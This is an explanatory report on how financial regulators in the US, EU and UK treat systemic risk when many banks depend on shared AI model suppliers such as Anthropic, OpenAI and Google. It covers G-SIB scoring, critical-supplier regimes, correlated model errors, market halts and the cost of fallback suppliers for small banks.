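Since July, Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. Fortune (2026) described the announcement as a reset of the company's turbulent relationship with Washington. Earlier access should make a sudden withdrawal less likely, since officials will see problems sooner, but it also gives them more opportunity to delay a model before any bank has it. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to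 block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair legal process.

Foreign banks depend on the same American decisions and have less influence over them. Rees wants Britain to build its own models and form ties with AI companies in countries such as France and China. Open-weight models offer some protection, because no government can delete a copy that a bank has already downloaded. Such a model would keep a bank's document search or customer service running but would not replace Mythos for finding flaws.

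### Shareholders and joint ventures

Large financial firms also own stakes in AI companies. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, the investors included funds run by BlackRock, Blackstone, Fidelity and Goldman Sachs. Goldman is also a partner in Anthropic's joint venture with Wall Street firms, and it was among the first banks to confirm that it had Mythos. Despite this overlap, nothing public shows that investing in Anthropic helped a bank get access, and Fifth Third's payments business is a simpler explanation for its access.

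These stakes confer little control. Anthropic was valued at more than $900 billion by June, so even a $9 billion holding would be less than 1% of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares, can choose a majority of the directors. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, yet a report by Amazon's researchers led to the shutdown of Anthropic's best models. Amazon's large stake evidently didn't give it a way to settle the matter privately or a reason to keep quiet.

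The joint venture gives its financial partners a say in a business that sells services built on Claude. That business depends on Anthropic's models, but Anthropic has many other customers, so the partners have probably gained a source of income rather than power over who gets which model.

The income could still matter for incumbents, because a bank that owns shares in AI companies gets a little money back if those companies take a larger share of the profits in finance. But most of the gain on a fund goes to the clients who invested in it, and the bank keeps only its fees and the return on its own money. A community bank has no comparable hedge. Anthropic has filed confidentially to go public, and a community bank could buy shares if the listing goes ahead, but US law tightly restricts the shares that banks may hold for themselves.

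## Which firms count as systemically important when finance runs on shared AI

The US government's sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 did banks little harm, but a longer loss of a more widely used model could hurt many of them at once. Regulators have well-developed rules for banks whose failure would damage the whole financial system, but their rules for the companies that banks depend on are much newer.

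### How regulators score the largest banks

Every November the Financial Stability Board publishes a list of global systemically important banks, based on a score designed by the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards. The score has five categories, each worth 20%, with 13 indicators in total. In each category, it measures a bank's share of the total for a large sample of the world's biggest banks. The last column gives made-up shares for an example bank.

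| Category | What it measures | Example bank's share |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total loans, securities and other exposures | 4% |
| Interconnection | What the bank owes other financial firms, what they owe it, and the securities it has issued | 3% |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of securities, underwriting and trading that other banks would have to take over | 4% |
| Complexity | Derivatives, securities held for trading and assets that are hard to value | 4% |
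| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts outside the home country | 3% |

The average is 3.6%, or a score of 360 on the Basel Committee's scale. Banks that score at least 130 join the list, and their score determines their "bucket". The example bank would be in bucket 3, so it would need extra shareholders' capital equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. If those assets came to $1 trillion, it would need an extra $20 billion.

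The 2026 list has the same 29 banks as the year before, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business news report.

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
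| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen banks, including Deutsche Bank, Mitsubishi UFJ, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

BNP Paribas moved up a bucket in 2026 and Mitsubishi UFJ moved down one.

The Federal Reserve also applies its own formula to US banks, which must meet whichever surcharge is higher. The Fed's formula replaces substitutability with a bank's reliance on short-term borrowing from markets. It measures banks against fixed totals, so a growing bank's score rises even if all its rivals grow just as fast. Six US banks now face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel formula, and the gap is the widest on record, though Fed reforms could shrink it (Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*).

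### Where AI enters the score

None of the 13 indicators measures how much a bank depends on an AI supplier. Substitutability comes closest, but it measures how hard it would be for other banks to replace this one, not how hard it would be for this bank to replace Anthropic or OpenAI. Two banks with the same balance sheet get the same score even if one runs its fraud checks and customer service on a single rented model and the other runs everything itself.

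AI could raise a score indirectly by helping a bank grow, but the effect would be small. Suppose better fraud detection raises the example bank's share of payments from 4% to 6%, and its share of total exposures rises from 4% to 4.4%. Payments count for a third of the substitutability category, so the larger payments share adds 13 points. The growth in size adds 8. The score rises from 360 to 381, and the bank stays in bucket 3. If AI made every large bank 10% bigger, no Basel score would change, because each bank's share would stay the same.

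The process is also slow. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) used data from the end of 2024 for capital requirements that start in January 2027. On that timetable, growth in 2026 would affect a bank's capital requirement in January 2029.

Supervisors have some room to act sooner. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* lets them use judgement to move a bank to a different bucket from the one its score implies. Banks on the list must also plan for their own failure and meet higher standards of risk management. A supervisor could use those plans to find out which AI services a bank can't run without. That seems more useful than adjusting the bank's capital, which can absorb losses but can't restore a failed AI service.

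### What the list does to competition

Being on the list costs a bank money that smaller rivals don't have to pay. If shareholders expect a 10% return and the debt that the bank would otherwise use costs 5%, $20 billion of extra capital costs the example bank about $1 billion a year.

Being on the list may also help a bank, because investors who expect a government to rescue the largest banks will lend to them more cheaply. A saving of 0.1 percentage points on $1 trillion of bonds and uninsured deposits would be worth $1 billion a year, enough to cancel the cost of the surcharge. The Financial Stability Board's 2021 review of these rules found that this borrowing advantage had shrunk since the 2008 crisis but had not disappeared. To reduce it further, regulators make the listed banks issue debt that takes losses if the bank fails.

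AI could make an expected government rescue more valuable to a bank. If AI agents moved deposits out of a bank at the first bad headline, much of the money would probably go to the banks that depositors think the government would save.

### Nonbanks in the United States

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, US regulators can also designate a nonbank as systemically important if its distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, makes the decision by a two-thirds vote that must include the secretary's. The company then comes under the Fed's supervision and faces stricter standards.

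The council has designated four companies this way: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. MetLife won a court case against its designation in 2016, and the council released the others, ending with Prudential in 2018. No nonbank has held the status since.

This power almost certainly doesn't extend to AI developers. The law covers only companies with at least 85% of their revenue or assets tied to financial activities, and Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money by selling models to every industry. A large payments or brokerage business owned by an AI company might qualify.

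Current policy makes new designations unlikely even for financial companies. In 2023 the council dropped a policy of trying to regulate risky activities before designating individual companies, but Scott Bessent, who now chairs it, has taken a more deregulatory line. In a letter published with the council's annual report in December 2025, he complained of burdensome rules adopted in the name of financial stability and announced a working group on AI.

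The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets US bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. Regulators already use it to examine suppliers of core banking systems. It could probably cover an AI company that processed a bank's payments, but it is less clear that it covers one that only rents out a model.

### The EU's list of critical suppliers

The EU has gone further. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European financial supervisory authorities name a technology supplier as a critical third party. They consider four things:

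- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
- how important its financial customers are, including how many of them are systemically important
- how far those customers rely on it for critical functions
- how easily they could replace it

The authorities published their first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and FIS, but no specialist AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral. Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models, but the authorities listed them mainly as cloud suppliers.

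The absence of AI developers makes sense under the criteria, because few banks had handed critical functions to a language model when the authorities collected their data. But it leaves a gap in oversight. A bank can rent Claude through Amazon's cloud, in which case its supervisors oversee Amazon but not Anthropic, which develops the model.

A listed supplier gets a lead overseer, which can demand information, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes. The overseer can charge a supplier that refuses to cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with $36.5 billion of annual revenue, that is at most $1 million a day, or about $180 million in all. The recommendations aren't binding, but if a supplier ignores them, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of its service.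 A listed supplier from outside the EU must also set up an EU subsidiary within a year for banks to keep using it.

### Britain's regime

In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, after consulting the financial regulators. The test is whether a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set rules for the supplier, investigate it, order it to do or stop doing something, and limit or ban its services to financial firms. Their rules require critical suppliers to plan for ending a service in an orderly way, which is the requirement most relevant when an AI model is withdrawn.

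The powers are strong, but Britain has been slow to use them. A year after the rules took effect in January 2025, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and a committee of MPs urged it to name the critical AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. In July 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) still stressed the importance of "operationalising" the regime, which suggests that no supplier was under oversight yet.

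### If a model fails or disappears

The table compares what each set of rules could do if many banks suddenly lost the same AI model.

| Rules | Do they cover AI developers? | Before a failure | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global bank list | No, only banks | More capital, and plans for the bank's own failure | Capital absorbs losses |
| US nonbank designation | Almost certainly not | Nothing | Nothing |
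| EU supplier regime | Yes, but the first list names none of the specialists | Inspections and recommendations | Regulators can tell banks to leave a supplier |
| UK supplier regime | Yes, once the Treasury designates one | Binding rules, tests and exit plans | Regulators can give the supplier orders |

The EU's strongest power is to tell banks to stop using a supplier, which does nothing if the supplier has already stopped serving them. Britain could, more usefully, order a supplier to help its customers move to another model. But neither could have overruled the order that made Fable 5 unavailable in June.

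Both supplier regimes also cover a supplier's operations rather than its finances. A bank on the global list must hold capital against losses, but no regulator requires this of an AI developer, even though one could go bankrupt while banks depend on its models. Another company would probably buy the models and keep them running, since they would be the developer's most valuable remaining asset. But the sale could take months, and the buyer could raise the price.

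### How many firms share the same suppliers

The best official evidence on shared dependence is a 2024 survey of financial firms in Britain by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. It found that outside companies had implemented 33% of the firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three most-used model suppliers accounted for 44% of those the firms named, up from 18%. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) calls the survey one of the richest public sources on the subject.

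The rise from 18% to 44% is less alarming than it looks, because the 2022 survey came before ChatGPT, when "AI model" mostly meant something quite different. The firms also rated only 16% of the outside systems as highly material to their business. The 44% and 16% figures are now two years old, though, and these systems have surely become more important since.

In a newer survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which closed in January 2026, 615 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators answered a question about which companies' models they used. OpenAI was named by 69%, Google by 47% and Anthropic by 32%. These percentages overlap because most respondents use several suppliers, so they aren't market shares. The financial firms named about 2.6 suppliers each on average, so many could in theory switch if one failed. But a bank might use one company's model to write code and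 another's to answer customers, with neither set up to take over the other's work.

Counting contracts also understates the dependence. A community bank might buy a money-laundering detection tool from FIS, an office assistant from Microsoft and a call-center system from a start-up. It would have contracts with three suppliers, but all three products could run on Claude. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) tried to trace such links from more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organizations. As the paper acknowledges, public documents leave out private deals. Contracts between banks and their suppliers are mostly private.

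Regulators could ask for the contracts, and EU banks already have to keep a register of theirs. But few regulators in the Cambridge survey collected data on their firms' dependence on AI suppliers, and nearly half had no plans to start within two years.

### Common outages and common decisions

Sharing a supplier can cause harm in two quite different ways, and the remedies for one may not help with the other.

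In a common outage, the model stops working at many firms at once. This might happen because of a technical fault, a government order, or a supplier shutting down its own service to contain an attack. In the middle of the Bank of England's three scenarios for AI and cyber risk, the large banks defend themselves well, but trouble spreads through smaller suppliers that many firms share. A shared supplier can also cause widespread disruption without any attack, as in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world.

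In a common decision, the model works normally but leads many firms to do the same thing. Suppose 50 funds each hold $1 billion of the same bonds, and each has a 10% chance of selling after some piece of bad news. If they decide independently, they sell $5 billion on average, and more than $12 billion only about once in a thousand times. If they all follow the same model, there is a 10% chance that they sell all $50 billion at once, and otherwise none of them sells. The average is still $5 billion, but the market might not be able to absorb a $50 billion sale.

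Lending could go wrong in the same way. If a supplier updated a model shared by many banks and the new version rated restaurants as slightly riskier, restaurants across the country could suddenly find it harder to borrow, even though no bank had changed its policy. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft of 12 voluntary practices, warns that suppliers may change the underlying model without adequate notice.

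So far, the danger of shared AI causing outages at many firms at once is better documented than the danger of it leading them to make the same decisions. Trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for research, coding and other low-risk work, according to the Bank of England, and the evidence on whether AI-driven funds trade alike is mixed. But regulators are also looking less hard for similar decisions than for shared outages. In the Financial Stability Board's survey of its members, only a limited number collected any data on whether AI was making markets move together.

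### Fallback suppliers

A second supplier is the obvious protection against an outage. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests that firms using outside AI for important and risky work have an exit plan, which could involve switching to another supplier or doing the work by hand.

A second supplier helps a lot if its failures are unrelated to the first's. Suppose each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If the failures are unrelated, both will be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a cloud service they share, both will be down at once for more than four hours a year. So a bank should check which cloud its backup runs on before paying for it. An open-weight model on the bank's own computers avoids the problem, though it may be weaker.

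Doing the work by hand gets harder the longer a firm has used AI. The draft describes an insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. AI now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, down from at least a business day. If each assessment took an hour of staff time, the insurer would need about 25 full-time staff to do them by hand. It probably won't keep 25 underwriters on staff in case of an outage, and after a few years the people who remember how to do the work may have left.

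Adding a second supplier does much less to stop firms from making the same decisions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Test questions aren't trading decisions, but the result suggests that a market split evenly between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be less diverse than it looked.

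### Market-wide halts and stand-in banks

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asks in *Agents of change* (2026) whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers. In the US, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and stops for the day if it falls 20%. A pause gives people time to find out whether the news behind the fall is real. It might help AI agents less, because they could reach the same conclusion when trading resumes unless somebody changes their instructions during the pause.

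A badly designed halt can also speed up selling, because traders rush to get out before it starts. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after it ended trading early on two of the first four days. Many people blamed the rule, which left only a small gap between the fall that triggered a pause and the fall that closed the market.

A kill switch on the AI models would be riskier than a halt in trading. If 40 banks used one model both to trade and to check payments for fraud, switching it off to stop the trading would also cause a payments outage. Regulators would need a way to stop what the model does in one market without stopping everything else, and whether this is possible depends on how each bank has connected the model.

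Simulations could show whether such a switch would be needed. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are working on Project Logos, an experiment in which language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. It could help identify which design features lead agents to herd. The results will depend on how well the simulated market resembles a real one, but unlike a survey, the experiment can test models before funds rely on them.

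Breeden also asks whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during an outage, as Ukrainian banks have arranged to do during wartime power cuts. This seems the most promising of these ideas for ordinary customers. Someone whose bank has lost its systems mostly needs to buy food and pay rent, and another bank could handle that with little more than a recent balance. It would also help smaller banks compete, since customers would have less reason to choose a bank because it seemed least likely to go down.

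### Do the costs favor the largest firms?

Most of these protections cost about the same whatever the size of the bank. If keeping a second AI supplier connected and tested costs $2 million a year, that is 0.01% of JPMorgan's technology budget. A community bank with $500 million of assets that spends the same share of its assets on technology as JPMorgan has a technology budget of $2.25 million, and the second supplier would take nearly 90% of it.

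In its draft, the Financial Stability Board says that smaller and simpler firms may need only some of the 12 practices. The Bank of England has noted that the cost of cyber resilience can be a significant barrier to growth for smaller firms, and it sees a stronger case for shared defenses that firms could use without building their own. The burden on smaller firms could still grow informally if examiners or business customers came to expect every bank to do what the largest ones do.

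The effect on suppliers is harder to predict. Regulators directly oversee only the suppliers they name, which are the largest, and the EU charges those suppliers fees to cover the cost. But banks also have to check every supplier they use, named or not. The draft recommends asking for independent certification and detailed disclosures about each model. OpenAI can answer many such requests, but a start-up with 20 staff may lose the contract because it can't.

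Banks may also treat a supplier's place on the critical list as a mark of quality, although the UK rules forbid suppliers from presenting their designation as an endorsement. If banks did this, a policy meant to address dependence on a few companies would bring those companies more customers.

Putting the duty on the suppliers that small banks share is the approach least likely to favor large banks. If FIS had to keep a tested fallback for every AI product it sells, each of its client banks would be protected without hiring anyone. The EU already oversees FIS as a critical supplier, and US regulators can examine it under the 1962 law. FIS would pass on the cost, but each bank's share would be small because FIS serves thousands of institutions. For example, a $2 million fallback shared by 2,000 banks would cost each bank $1,000.
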